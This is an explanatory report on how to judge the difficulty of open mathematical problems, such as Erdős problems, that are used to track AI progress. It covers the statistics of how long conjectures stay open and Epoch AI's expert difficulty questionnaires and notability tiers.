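# Measuring the difficulty of research-level tasks used to track AI progress

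## What makes one open problem harder than another?

An open problem is a precisely stated research question that nobody has answered. Many open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science (the study of what computers can compute, and how fast) are conjectures, which are statements proposed as true but not proved. A mathematician settles a conjecture by proving or disproving it, sometimes with a single counterexample. One much-used collection comes from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of questions before his death in 1996 and offered cash prizes for solving many of them. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester gathers them on a website, which listed 565 as solved and 652 as open in August 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026).

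AI systems now solve some of the problems on lists of open problems, and people who follow AI increasingly treat the solved ones as milestones. Treating them this way assumes that someone can say how hard each problem was. Difficulty here means the effort that a given kind of solver, with given knowledge, should expect to spend solving the problem, such as hours of a mathematician's work or dollars of computing. If a problem is still open, nobody has observed how much effort solving it takes.

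### How a solution gets checked

A school exercise has an answer key. An open problem has none, so a claimed solution needs some other check.

The oldest method is refereeing, in which a specialist reads the proof for a journal. In the second round of First Proof, a project in which mathematicians set AI systems problems from their own unpublished work, 30 referees reviewed 39 submissions for correctness, novelty, exposition and citations. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) write in *FrontierMath Erdős* that refereeing gives nuanced verdicts, but that it is subjective and has to be repeated for every new system.

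A proof assistant uses a program, rather than a human reader, to check a proof. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, an author writes both the statement and its proof in a formal language, and a small core program, the kernel, checks every step. The kernel confirms only that the proof establishes the statement as typed. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that it is a separate question whether that statement matches the intended problem, whether the result is new and whether it matters. Answers produced without Lean can also be correct but miss the intended problem. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63 of a Google DeepMind system's answers to Erdős problems were graded technically correct, but 50 of those 63 answered a reading of the question that Erdős had not intended.

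Some problems ask for an object or an algorithm, such as a graph with certain properties. For these, a mathematician can write a program that checks whether a proposed solution to that particular problem works. Epoch AI, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, calls such a program a verifier. A verifier can confirm a correct solution, but it cannot show that no solution exists.

The mathematician Terence Tao separates finding a proof from verifying it, explaining it, getting other mathematicians to digest it and working it into the textbooks (Tao 2026, *Mathematics in the Age of AI*). None of these steps measures difficulty. The proof assistant Lean, for example, accepts proofs of trivial results and deep theorems in the same way.

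### Why open problems became milestones

AI developers turned to open problems partly because models were getting close to full marks on other tests, a history Skuse traces in *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*. In 2019 Google DeepMind released a huge set of school-level questions with short answers. Some models scored roughly 35% at release, and by 2023 the best scored over 90%. GPT-4 later scored 92% on GSM8K, a 2021 set of 8,500 word problems for bright middle-school pupils. On MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems also from 2021, scores rose from 5% at release to 94.8% in 2024. In 2025 experimental systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad within the contest's time limits. For FrontierMath, Epoch AI had mathematicians write several hundred harder questions, up to research level.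 Expecting models to reach high scores on those as well, it added FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection without known answers.

Olympiad problems are "challenging puzzles with known answers" (Quanta Magazine, *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, 2026), so success on them did not show that AI could do research. An open problem has no complete solution in the literature for a model to reproduce. Adamczewski and Bloom see a deeper advantage in that open problems directly test whether AI can advance a field. *OpenProblemBench* (2026), a set of 82 problems in mathematics and theoretical physics, is based on the same reasoning. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) describes solving an open problem as one form of the final test of mathematical discovery, for both people and machines.

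All this makes open problems a good test of whether AI can find something new. But solving one doesn't show how hard the solution was to find, and people can mistake several other properties of a problem for difficulty.

### What difficulty is not

The most common proxy for difficulty is notability, meaning how much a solution would matter to researchers, but the two can differ. The Collatz conjecture is that any starting number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. The blog post *Determing which math problems are hard is a hard problem* (2024) rates the conjecture as hard but doubts that it is a good problem, since work on it has led to little mathematics of interest. In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Terence Tao*, Tao said that problems can be made arbitrarily difficult, and that the interesting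 ones are those where existing techniques do 90% of the job. Erdős's prizes don't separate notability from difficulty, because the amounts reflected his view of a problem's importance, its difficulty or both.

A problem can also stay open because nobody works on it, so judging its difficulty requires knowing how much serious effort people have put into it. Feng and colleagues ran their system on 700 Erdős problems marked open and got 13 meaningful solutions, eight of which were already in the literature. The experts on the team judged that none of the five new solutions amounted to a research paper by itself, and the team attributed the problems' open status to "obscurity rather than difficulty". One problem had been answered in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without any awareness that the question was one of Erdős's. Tao has similarly warned, according to the news site The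 Decoder, that a problem that has been on a list for 50 years may not have received 50 years of effort.

Even a famous problem can get little attention. The Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers, dates from 1859, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute promised a million dollars for a solution. Few people were working on it despite the prize, judging by the headline of Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve*.

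Proof length is an unreliable measure of a problem's difficulty, because the same problem can have proofs of different lengths. The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Its first proof needed a computer to work through a great many cases. Mathematicians later found a shorter, simpler proof, but that did not change how much effort the first one had taken. A short solution can also be hard to find, and verifiers are useful because they can check such a solution with little effort.

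Even experts can mistake a hard problem for one that needs a new method. Many mathematicians believed that proving the Schinzel–Zassenhaus conjecture, a statement about polynomials, would require a new mathematical invention. Vesselin Dimitrov proved it by combining techniques more than 40 years old, according to a Quanta Magazine article reposted under the title *Riemann Hypothesis*. Erdős's first serious problem, from 1931, was to determine how tightly one can pack whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refuted his conjectured answer in 2026 with an argument from linear algebra. Epoch AI acknowledges in *About FrontierMath* that it will become clear which open problems need new theory only once there are solutions to analyse.

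Computer scientists also use "hard" in a technical sense, to describe a task's computational complexity, which is how fast the number of steps grows as the input grows. Finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities, the travelling salesperson problem, is hard in this sense as far as anyone knows. The research question is whether a fast algorithm exists that works for all such lists. A research question can be settled even when the computational task it concerns is impossible. In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a procedure to decide whether any given polynomial equation has a whole-number solution, and in 1970 mathematicians completed a proof that no such procedure exists.

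### Hard for whom?

Even with those five set aside, a problem's difficulty depends on who tries to solve it. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Epoch AI that some colleagues are far better than he is at mathematics overall, yet he proves theorems that they probably could not prove in the same time, because they approach problems differently. Difficulty also varies between AI models. Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on a fixed problem set, meaning one that is chosen before testing and has every result reported. The set contained 68 conjectures from Erdős's list, and each model could spend $300 per conjecture. GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four models resolved none.

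A problem's difficulty also depends on what mathematicians already know. James Maynard of the University of Oxford, quoted in Nautilus, compares two famous conjectures about primes to a remote archipelago, far from anything mathematicians have proved. New results can quickly make related problems easier. After an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a question about points in the plane, four mathematicians used related techniques to disprove a version of another of his conjectures. By about the end of October 2026, Epoch AI (2026) counted 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved, all of which were open in August.

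How hard a problem appears also depends on the budget for each attempt. In repeated runs, GPT-6 Astra disproved one of the 68, a conjecture about infinite graphs, in all six attempts, at costs from $47 to $271. With a $100 cap, only two of those attempts would have succeeded. The model proved another conjecture in one of three attempts. That attempt cost $363, so with a $300 cap the conjecture would have appeared too hard for the model.

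### An illustrative model

Some large undertakings are hard in a predictable way. Giving a laptop to every child is one: a planner can estimate the resources it would take. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contrasts such tasks with "problems of unknown difficulty", where the size of the cost is itself the unknown. A simple formula helps in thinking about them. It is an illustration and makes no claim to describe real research closely. Let a solver spend effort *e* on problem *i*, whose difficulty is *d*ᵢ in the same units. Then

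P(solved) = 1 − exp(−*e*/*d*ᵢ).

Iida (1984) used the same form in search theory for the chance of finding a hidden target. Under this form, each further hour has the same chance of success as the one before, and the average effort needed is *d*ᵢ. An easy problem with a difficulty of 10 hours therefore takes 10 hours on average, and a hard one with a difficulty of 1,000 hours takes 1,000.

| Effort spent | Chance of solving the easy problem | Chance of solving the hard problem |
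|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 10 hours | 63% | 1% |
| 100 hours | over 99.9% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 hours | practically 100% | 63% |

Suppose an observer thinks an open problem is equally likely to be the easy one or the hard one. If nobody has tried to solve it, the fact that it is still open is no evidence either way, no matter how long ago it was posed. After ten hours of failed work, the easy problem would still be open 37% of the time and the hard one 99% of the time, so the probability that this is the hard one rises to 73%. After fifty hours, that probability is over 99%.

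Two conjectures can have the same average time-to-proof, the years between a conjecture's posing and its proof or disproof, even if one is 100 times harder than the other. Suppose people spend 20 hours a year on the hard one and 12 minutes a year on the easy one, and that this gives each the same hazard rate, the chance per year that a problem still open will be resolved. If that rate is about 2%, both will take about 50 years on average.

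Attempting many problems can also make a hard problem look easy. A solver who spends up to ten hours on each of 100 problems that take about 1,000 hours each on average should expect to solve about one. Seen alone, that success looks like a 1,000-hour problem solved in under ten hours. To interpret it correctly, readers need to know how many problems were attempted and the expected time to solution, which is the total time spent on all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of solutions. Here that is about 1,000 hours, which matches the difficulty of the problems.

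Real collections mix problems of very different difficulty. If each tenfold band of difficulty holds a tenth of the problems, the formula implies that ten times the effort solves about ten percentage points more of them. Adamczewski (2026) found roughly that slope in *OEIS Open*, which ran language models on 492 little-studied conjectures about integer sequences. Cotton-Barratt had argued on general grounds in *Areas of endeavour* that returns to work on a problem of unknown difficulty should often grow with the logarithm of the resources. The *OEIS Open* result is weak support for the formula, since many other formulas would give the same slope if the difficulties were spread as widely.

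The model does not account for solvers learning from failed attempts or getting stuck, so the hundredth hour is seldom worth the same as the first. It also does not account for statements that may have neither a proof nor a disproof from the accepted axioms, which would have no finite *d*ᵢ.

### The measurements that are missing

The difficulty of an ordinary test is easy to estimate by giving the questions to people and recording what share succeed and how long they take. MATH, for example, was published with a score of about 40% for a typical computer science PhD student. No one has solved an open problem, so its recorded success rate is zero whether it is an easy problem that few people have tried or one that experts have failed to solve for decades.

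Solving time also fails as a measure of difficulty for open problems. Every attempt so far is a censored observation, meaning it shows only that the solver needed more effort than they spent, and usually nobody has recorded how much they spent. Open problems therefore lack the human solving time needed to calculate a system's time horizon, a popular measure of AI ability defined as the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the system completes with a 50% success rate.

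Litt distrusts solving time as a measure of difficulty, even when the data exist. The best students get about an hour and a half for an Olympiad problem, and many professional mathematicians would take longer because they are less motivated and don't confine themselves to contest techniques. First Proof avoids the missing data by using problems that its contributors have already solved, which means it can't include open problems.

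That leaves only judgement. A claim that AI is solving harder problems can be no more reliable than the measure of difficulty behind it, and that measure has to meet five requirements.

1. It is available before the solution. Litt thinks that the best way to judge difficulty may be to look at the finished proof, and he sees the danger: people can always decide afterwards that a problem was not so hard. An advance rating, a judgement of difficulty or notability recorded before anyone solves the problem, rules that out.
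2. Different judges agree on it. Bloom, who picked the 68 conjectures for their difficulty and interest, calls his choice "very personal and subjective" and expects that other mathematicians would draw up different lists.
3. It predicts effort. Problems with a higher rating must in fact cost more work, for the kind of solver in question. Expert opinion on the Schinzel–Zassenhaus conjecture shows how a confident rating can miss.
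4. It compares problems across fields. Number theory, combinatorics and graph theory have proved more accessible to language models than other areas, Quanta Magazine reports, so a run of solutions there may reflect the choice of field. A scale that works only within combinatorics cannot settle the matter.
5. It does not depend on whether AI succeeded. If "hard" means "AI has not solved it yet", then AI can never solve a hard problem, whatever it proves.

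## How long do conjectures stay open, and does age measure difficulty?

The simplest candidate measure of a problem's difficulty is its age, the number of years since it was posed. The table of problems reported solved with AI in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) lists the year each one was proposed. Mathematicians also value a theorem more the longer the question stayed open, and *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) gives Fermat's Last Theorem as an example.

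Age has advantages as a measure of difficulty because anyone can look it up before a solution appears, and it does not depend on whether AI succeeds. But we need to check whether older problems take more effort to solve.

### Counting the conjectures that are still open

In December 2010, Arbesman and Courtland tried to forecast in *New Scientist* when mathematicians would settle P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. They looked at how many years 18 solved mathematical problems had taken and put the chance of a solution by 2024 at roughly 50%. *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) describes the quarrel that followed on the magazine's website, in which one commenter objected that the method "looked only at problems that actually were solved".

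In an invented example with five conjectures, mathematicians solved A after 10 years, C after 30 and D after 50. B is still open after 20 years, and E after 120. B and E are censored observations because we know only that B will take more than 20 years to solve and E more than 120.

The standard way to use such cases is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers apply to patients who are still alive when a trial ends. For each age at which a conjecture was solved, it takes the conjectures that were open and under observation just before that age and calculates the fraction that stayed open. The product of these fractions up to a given age estimates the share of conjectures that stay open past that age.

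| Age | What happens | Open and observed just before | Estimated share still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | Someone solves A | 5 | 4/5 = 80% |
| 20 years | B leaves the count, still open | 4 | 80% |
| 30 years | Someone solves C | 3 | 80% × 2/3 = 53% |
| 50 years | Someone solves D | 2 | 53% × 1/2 = 27% |
| 120 years | E leaves the count, still open | 1 | 27% |

Without the open conjectures, B and E, every conjecture in the data was solved within 50 years. With them, an estimated 27% stay open longer than that. If the hazard rate is constant, its best estimate is the number of solutions divided by the total years that all the conjectures have spent open. That gives 3 solutions in 230 years, or one every 77 years, with B and E included, and 3 in 90 years, or one every 30, without them. Leaving out open problems therefore makes the waits look shorter, here by more than half.

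The estimator assumes that after year 20, B has the same prospects as the conjectures people have watched for longer. If recent conjectures are harder than old ones, or get more attention, the later part of the curve is a poor guide to B's future.

### Two larger datasets

Hisano and Sornette, both at ETH Zurich, included the open problems. They started from Wikipedia's list of about 160 conjectures, searched for the year each was stated and the year it was solved, if it had been, and dropped 16 whose dates they could not establish. That left 144 conjectures, 60 solved and 84 still open in January 2012.

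They then simulated histories of mathematics in which the rate of new conjectures grew by 2% a year, as in their data, and each conjecture received a random time-to-proof. They looked for the distribution of times that best reproduced the real pattern. Because short times seemed to be missing from the real data, they first removed everything under 20 years, which left 42 solved conjectures and 80 open ones. A constant hazard rate of 0.01 a year fitted well.

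Hisano and Sornette put little trust in this result. Three other distributions fitted about as well, and they had too little data to choose among them, so they kept the simplest, a constant rate. They warn in the abstract that there is too little data "to allow for a meaningful conclusion". *The Mathematical Intelligencer* published the study in 2014 under the more cautious title *Challenges to the assessment of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*.

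AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, also collected conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated their status in 2020. It used the Kaplan–Meier estimator to estimate the share still open at each age. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal (2020) reports that the result closely fits an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years. On that curve, half of the conjectures are still open 117 years after they were posed. The fit leaves out one point, at 750 years, where the estimated share drops to zero, because the spreadsheet function could not handle a zero.

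The two results are easy to misread because one is a rate and the other is a half-life. Under a constant hazard rate *r*, the share of conjectures still open after *t* years is exp(−*rt*), the mean wait is 1/*r*, and the half-life is about 0.69/*r*. Hisano and Sornette's rate of 0.01 per year therefore means a mean wait of 100 years and a half-life of 69. AI Impacts' half-life of 117 years means a rate of about 0.0059 per year and a mean wait of 169 years. Bergal's summary rounds that half-life to "about 100 years", which matches Hisano and Sornette's mean and makes the two studies seem to agree. Compared in the same unit, AI Impacts' estimate is 1.7 times Hisano and Sornette's, a wide gap given that both groups took their conjectures from Wikipedia.

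### The forecast for P versus NP

Hisano and Sornette end with a forecast of their own, a 41% chance that someone would solve P versus NP by 2024. They write that they combined the rate of 0.01 with the growth in the number of mathematicians. The rate alone gives the same figure if one counts the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook stated the problem precisely:

1 − exp(−0.01 × 53) = 1 − exp(−0.53) = 41%.

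The 41% figure is the chance, as of 1971, that the problem would be solved by 2024. But the problem was still open in 2012, and the 41 years before then account for 34 of the 41 percentage points. Assuming a constant rate of 1% a year, the chance of a solution in the remaining 12 years was 1 − exp(−0.12), or about 11%.

Growth in the number of mathematicians could raise the 11% figure. Hisano and Sornette use world population as a stand-in for that number, with growth of about 1.8% a year. If the hazard rate was 0.01 in 2012 and rises at the same pace, the 11% becomes 13%. If it was 0.01 in 1971 and has risen at that pace since, the 11% becomes 24%. But more mathematicians also pose more conjectures. In Hisano and Sornette's data, the number of new conjectures grows about as fast as the population, so a given problem need not get more attention than before.

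The starting date also matters. Lipton and Regan (2019), in *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved*, point out that P versus NP can be dated to 1971 or to 1956, when Kurt Gödel raised it in a letter to John von Neumann. Counting from 1956 raises the 41% to 49%.

| Calculation | Chance of a solution by 2024 |
|---|---|
| Constant rate of 0.01, counted from 1956 | 49% |
| Constant rate of 0.01, counted from 1971 | 41% |
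| Constant rate of 0.01, given that the problem was open in 2012 | 11% |
| Rate rising 1.8% a year from 0.01 in 2012, given that it was open in 2012 | 13% |
| Rate rising 1.8% a year from 0.01 in 1971, given that it was open in 2012 | 24% |
| AI Impacts' constant rate of 0.0059, given that it was open in 2012 | 7% |

P versus NP is still open, but that is weak evidence for or against any of these forecasts, since even Arbesman and Courtland gave it a 50% chance of staying open until 2024.

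### Which conjectures get onto the lists

Both larger studies describe conjectures that somebody thought worth recording on Wikipedia, but far more exist. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) uses conjectures from new mathematics papers, most of them uploaded between early February and late June 2026. After language models filtered the conjectures twice, 1,924 remained that appeared to be real and open. That is 13 times as many as Hisano and Sornette had from several centuries. A rate of 0.01 a year is at best an estimate for famous conjectures, and AI developers now run their systems on hundreds of obscure ones.

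A conjecture's fame can bias the estimate in either direction. Bergal suggests that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which would leave old open problems out of the data and make waits look shorter. Especially hard conjectures may also be more notable, which would make waits look longer. Nobody has measured either effect, so we don't know whether the estimate is too long or too short overall.

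The clearest gap in the data is quickly solved questions. Hisano and Sornette suspect that their data severely undercount conjectures that lasted between a few years and a few decades, since conjectures mostly become famous by resisting attempts to solve them or by playing a special part in the history of mathematics. This undercount can greatly inflate the average wait. Suppose that mathematicians pose 1,000 conjectures, of which 900 have a hazard rate of 0.2 a year and 100 have a rate of 0.005. The average wait overall is about 25 years. If a list includes only conjectures that stay open for at least 20 years, it will contain about 107 of them, 90 from the slow group, and their average wait will be about 190 years.

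A 2011 letter in *New Scientist* raised another problem, which Hisano and Sornette took up. Using a single distribution of waiting times means assuming that mathematics works the same way in every period, but the number of mathematicians has grown and their tools have probably improved. Growth also skews which waits we can observe. A conjecture that took 200 years to resolve must have been posed at least 200 years ago, and with growth of 2% a year, people 200 years ago were posing new conjectures at only about 2% of today's pace. Very long waits will therefore be rare in the data even if they are common among conjectures. Hisano and Sornette conclude that growth "essentially hides the true distribution".

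Growth also means that a year in the distant past counts for less than a recent one. If effort on a problem rises with population at 1.8% a year, a conjecture open for 100 years has received the equivalent of 46 years of effort at today's level. One open for 200 years has received the equivalent of 54, only about a sixth more.

### What age reveals about a single problem

If every conjecture had the same constant hazard rate, age would carry no information about difficulty. A conjecture open for 150 years would have the same 1% chance of being solved next year as one posed yesterday, and it would have stayed open longer only by luck. So anyone who thinks the close exponential fits describe each conjecture separately has a reason not to use age as a measure of difficulty.

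Conjectures probably don't all have the same chance of being solved in a given year, though. The honeycomb conjecture, which says that hexagons divide a surface into equal areas with the least total boundary, was recorded by 36 BCE, and Thomas Hales proved it in 1999. At a constant rate of 0.01 per year, the chance of a conjecture staying open that long is about one in 700 million. Hisano and Sornette acknowledge that about half a dozen of their solved conjectures clearly don't fit the model.

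Age is some evidence of difficulty when conjectures are solved at different rates. If half of a group has a constant hazard rate of 0.05 a year and the other half a constant rate of 0.005, the faster half will tend to be solved sooner. The longer a conjecture from this group has been open, the more likely it is to belong to the slower half.

| Age | Share of the group still open | Slow conjectures among those still open | Hazard rate of those still open |
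|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 100% | 50% | 2.8% a year |
| 10 years | 78% | 61% | 2.3% a year |
| 20 years | 64% | 71% | 1.8% a year |
| 50 years | 43% | 90% | 0.9% a year |
| 100 years | 31% | 99% | 0.5% a year |

After 50 years, about 90% of the conjectures still open are slow ones, so without other information, a 50-year-old open problem from this group is probably slow.

The existing data cannot show whether real conjectures behave like this. A lognormal distribution fitted Hisano and Sornette's data on 144 conjectures about as well as a constant rate did. With the parameter values they report, the lognormal's hazard rate falls from about 1.1% a year at age 50 to 0.6% at age 200. The data are therefore consistent both with age carrying no information about difficulty and with it carrying a good deal.

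Lipton and Regan find a similar conflict when they compare the constant rate with a rule based on random timing. If someone comes across a problem at a random moment in its lifetime, there is a 75% chance that it will stay open for at least another third of its present age. For a 300-year-old problem, that means a 75% chance of at least 100 more years, while a constant rate of 0.01 per year gives 37%. The rule depends on the moment being random, which it rarely is. Lipton, for example, heard of P versus NP within months of Cook's paper. Still, if problems have different rates, forecasts for very old problems would move towards the rule, because most of the problems still open would have low rates.

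None of this explains why some conjectures stay open longer than others. As in the earlier illustrative model, an easy problem that gets little work can stay open as long as a hard one. Each hazard rate below is the hours of work per year on a problem divided by its difficulty in hours.

| Problem | Difficulty | Attention per year | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy and popular | 200 hours | 10 hours | 0.05 |
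| Hard and popular | 2,000 hours | 10 hours | 0.005 |
| Easy and neglected | 200 hours | 1 hour | 0.005 |

The dates when conjectures were posed and solved cannot distinguish hard problems from neglected ones, even with more data and better statistics, because every pattern of solutions is equally likely for both.

If a new solver spends 200 hours on each problem, it has a 63% chance of solving the neglected easy one and a 10% chance of solving the hard one. If a list of old problems contains equal numbers of the two, about 87% of the new solver's successes will be on neglected easy problems. We should therefore expect a burst of solutions to decades-old problems from any tireless new solver, before it has solved many hard ones.

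Hazard rates can also change abruptly. At a rate of 0.01 a year, about 0.17 of Bloom's 68 Erdős conjectures should have been solved in three months. Epoch AI counted 17, a hundred times as many. The rate rose because of a change in who or what was working on the conjectures, which were practically the same age in October as in August.

### What "open" means on the Erdős problems website

A problem listed as open may already have been solved, a possibility the argument so far has ignored. On his website, Erdős Problems, Bloom warns in a disclaimer on the open problems that the status is his current belief, that there may be literature he does not know of, and that readers should search for it before putting in serious effort.

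According to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), the label "open" in practice means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and did not find one. This is very different from a mathematician trying to solve the problem and failing.

On 31 October 2025 the site listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open. Bubeck and colleagues had asked GPT-5 to look for an existing solution to every open problem. It found published solutions to ten and noteworthy partial progress on ten more. One of the ten solved problems, Problem 1043, comes from a 1958 paper and concerns the shadows that certain regions defined by polynomials cast on a line. Christian Pommerenke answered it in 1961, in a short remark between two theorems that relied on his earlier work in German. The paper's reviewer and many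 others missed the remark. Calculating the problem's age from the website in 2025 would have given 67 years, but it was solved after three.

A solution can also go unnoticed because it uses different vocabulary. Problem 515, about the growth of certain functions, dates from 1961. A 1984 paper proved a more general result but doesn't mention Erdős or his question, so a search for the problem's own terms would probably have missed it.

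Some problems had already been solved when people thought they were open. Feng and colleagues mention Problem 707, which has a negative time-to-proof because Marshall Hall published a counterexample in 1947, decades before Erdős posed the question. Quanta Magazine reports that on Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced that he and a friend had used an AI model to solve Problem 333. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled it in a 1977 paper.

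The Kaplan–Meier estimator can account for conjectures that are still open, but it cannot correct records that list a conjecture as open long after it was solved. The date a problem's status changed is also an unreliable guide to when it was solved. According to Quanta Magazine, 111 problems on the site went from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but some of those changes only meant that someone had found or verified an old proof. Errors in recorded status also affect success rates. Jiang and colleagues note that nobody had independently checked the status of each of the 700 problems on which Feng and colleagues ran their system.

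Even the number of open problems depends on which labels count as open. *Open Erdös Problems Milestone* (Huschenbeth, 2026) lists six labels besides "open" in the site's data file that count as open to some extent. They include "falsifiable", for a problem that a finite counterexample could settle, and "independent", for a statement that the usual axioms can neither prove nor disprove. The website colours "falsifiable" problems red, as it does open ones. A survival study that counts an independent statement as open will record it as unsolved indefinitely, because the proof it would need cannot exist.

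These mistakes are becoming easier to correct. After GPT-5's finds, Bloom, Tao and others began posting failed literature searches on the site too. Bubeck and colleagues call such a post a "soft certificate" that the literature probably contains no solution. It makes the label "open" more reliable, but it doesn't show that anyone has tried to find a proof.

### Can anyone measure attention?

To judge a conjecture's difficulty from its age, we need to know how much work people have done on it since it was posed. The most obvious signs of that work are papers, citations and partial results.

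Adamczewski tried the first two on the 492 conjectures in his collection from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. For each conjecture, he counted the links and references on the encyclopedia's entry for its sequence, and he searched OpenAlex, a database of scholarly works, for texts that mention the sequence. He also used a language model to extract who proposed each conjecture and when, and obtained dates for 489 of them.

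He calls the result a proxy. A paper may cite a sequence without addressing the conjecture about it. The counts are also often too low to distinguish one problem from another. For 47% of the conjectures, the sequence's entry lists no links or references. Zhi-Wei Sun, a prolific mathematician, proposed 37% of the conjectures, and others have probably not examined all of his carefully.

Citations also partly measure notability. Authors cite a famous conjecture to explain why their own result matters, so a hundred such citations may represent very little work on the conjecture itself. Failed attempts usually leave nothing to cite. As a graduate student, Mehtaab Sawhney, one of Bubeck's co-authors, spent some time on Erdős Problem 490 before finding that Endre Szemerédi had solved it in 1976, in a paper called "On a problem of P. Erdős". Sawhney's effort is on record only because he mentioned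 it in a paper about something else.

Partial results are better evidence of difficulty than age. A paper that proves a special case or improves a bound shows that someone worked on the problem and that the methods of the time did not fully solve it. Adamczewski and Bloom use this kind of evidence to distinguish among the Erdős problems that AI has solved. They describe many as obscure and forgotten, and solved with simple modifications of well-known techniques. Three others, the unit distance conjecture and Problems 146 and 183, were famous in their fields and had been the subject of numerous papers and partial results.

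Yet partial results can't be converted reliably into hours of work. Each one may also reduce the work that remains, so a long series of them can mean that a problem is hard or that it is nearly solved. A lack of partial results could mean that nobody has tried the problem, or that many people tried and found no way to start. Even a famous old problem may have had few people working on it at any one time, as with the Riemann hypothesis.

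In principle, mathematicians could record which problems they are working on and when. Each problem page on Bloom's website has a field where users can declare that they are working on the problem. On a page of seven problems captured in December 2025, one of them with a $500 prize, all seven fields were empty. *What makes a theorem interesting?* proposes adding a result's history to a profile of its features. The Erdős database could supply part of that history, the date when someone posed the problem, but no list records the number of failed attempts.

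Adamczewski published the cost of his successful runs, which allows a small check of whether older conjectures took more effort to resolve. The five most expensive conjectures that his models resolved, at $86 to $130 each, all date from between 2020 and 2025, while one from 2005 cost $3 and one from 2007 cost $4. This comparison covers only conjectures that the models resolved, nearly all of them little known, so we can't extend it to famous problems. But the result is what one would expect if mathematicians had left the older conjectures alone. Adamczewski notes that the proposal date is almost always the day the conjecture's text first entered the database, so if a conjecture has no references or partial results, its age measures only how long ago someone added it to an entry.

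## Can mathematicians say in advance how hard a problem is?

A specialist can sometimes tell whether a problem is hard or just neglected, which cannot be determined from dates and citations. Someone who has spent years in a field often knows who has tried a problem, which methods they used and where they got stuck, even if none of it appeared in a journal. Epoch AI asked for this kind of knowledge when it built FrontierMath: Open Problems, its collection of unsolved problems whose solutions a program can check.

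### What Epoch AI asked

Epoch AI released a pilot version with 14 problems in early 2026. According to *FrontierMath*, the motive was that AI systems had solved several Erdős problems, and it was hard to tell how much effort people had previously put into them. For the pilot, mathematicians proposed problems from their own research and filled in a questionnaire about each one.

Contributors estimated how many mathematicians had seriously attempted the problem, and their answers ranged from 2–4 to 50–100. They also guessed how long the mathematician most capable of solving it would have to work full time to have a 50% chance of success. Those answers ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years.

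Answers to the time question are close to direct estimates of difficulty, at least for one kind of solver. If every hour of work has the same chance of success, the average effort needed is about 1.4 times the effort that gives a 50% chance. But the mathematicians generally warned Epoch that these guesses were quite possibly "no better than noise". Epoch thinks the wide range of guesses still carries a little information. The longest guess is between 40 and 520 times the shortest, so even guesses that are typically wrong by a factor of five would usually put those two problems in the right order. They would be little use for ordering the problems in the middle.

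One problem in the pilot is to find a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have exactly the symmetries in M23, a group of about ten million symmetries. M23 is one of the 26 "sporadic" groups, which are exceptions in the classification of the building blocks of finite symmetry. Epoch AI's *Inverse Galois* records the answers given before anyone had found such a polynomial.

| Question | Answer for the M23 problem |
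|---|---|
| How many mathematicians know the problem well? | Most of a subfield, about 100 |
| How many have made a serious attempt? | 5–10 |
| How long would an expert need? | 3–12 months |
| How notable would a solution be? | A major advance in a subfield |
| Where would it appear? | In a strong specialty journal |
| Would it lead to more interesting mathematics? | Fairly likely |
| How probable is it that the problem is solvable as stated? | 95–99% |

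Epoch lists its own staff as the contributor of this problem, and only the contributor answered the questions.

We can check the answers about attempts and time against each other. Suppose five capable people each spent three months on the problem, for a total of 15 months. If an expert has a 50% chance of solving it in three months, the problem had only a 3% chance of remaining unsolved after all that work. If an expert needs twelve months for a 50% chance, that figure rises to 42%. So either the upper end of the time estimate is closer to the truth, or the serious attempts were shorter than three months, or the people who made them were not the best placed to solve the problem. Asking how long each person had worked would have settled this, but the questionnaire did not include that question.

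### Four tiers of notability

The full version came out in July 2026, and Epoch AI expanded it to 50 problems. Thomas Bloom and Daniel Litt sit on its editorial board with Dan Romik of the University of California, Davis. The board reviewed the proposed problems, and Epoch AI sorts them into four tiers.

| Tier | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | Someone posed the problem at least 10 years ago, and at least two independent teams have worked on it. It connects to broader questions, but no large research programme gives it priority. |
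| Solid result | A strong researcher in the area would be happy if their median output dealt with problems of this calibre. Few people outside the subfield would engage with it. |
| Major advance | The median person in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note and probably learn the outline of the solution. |
| Breakthrough | The median mathematician in any area would want to know. The solution might be one of the year's best results in all of mathematics. |

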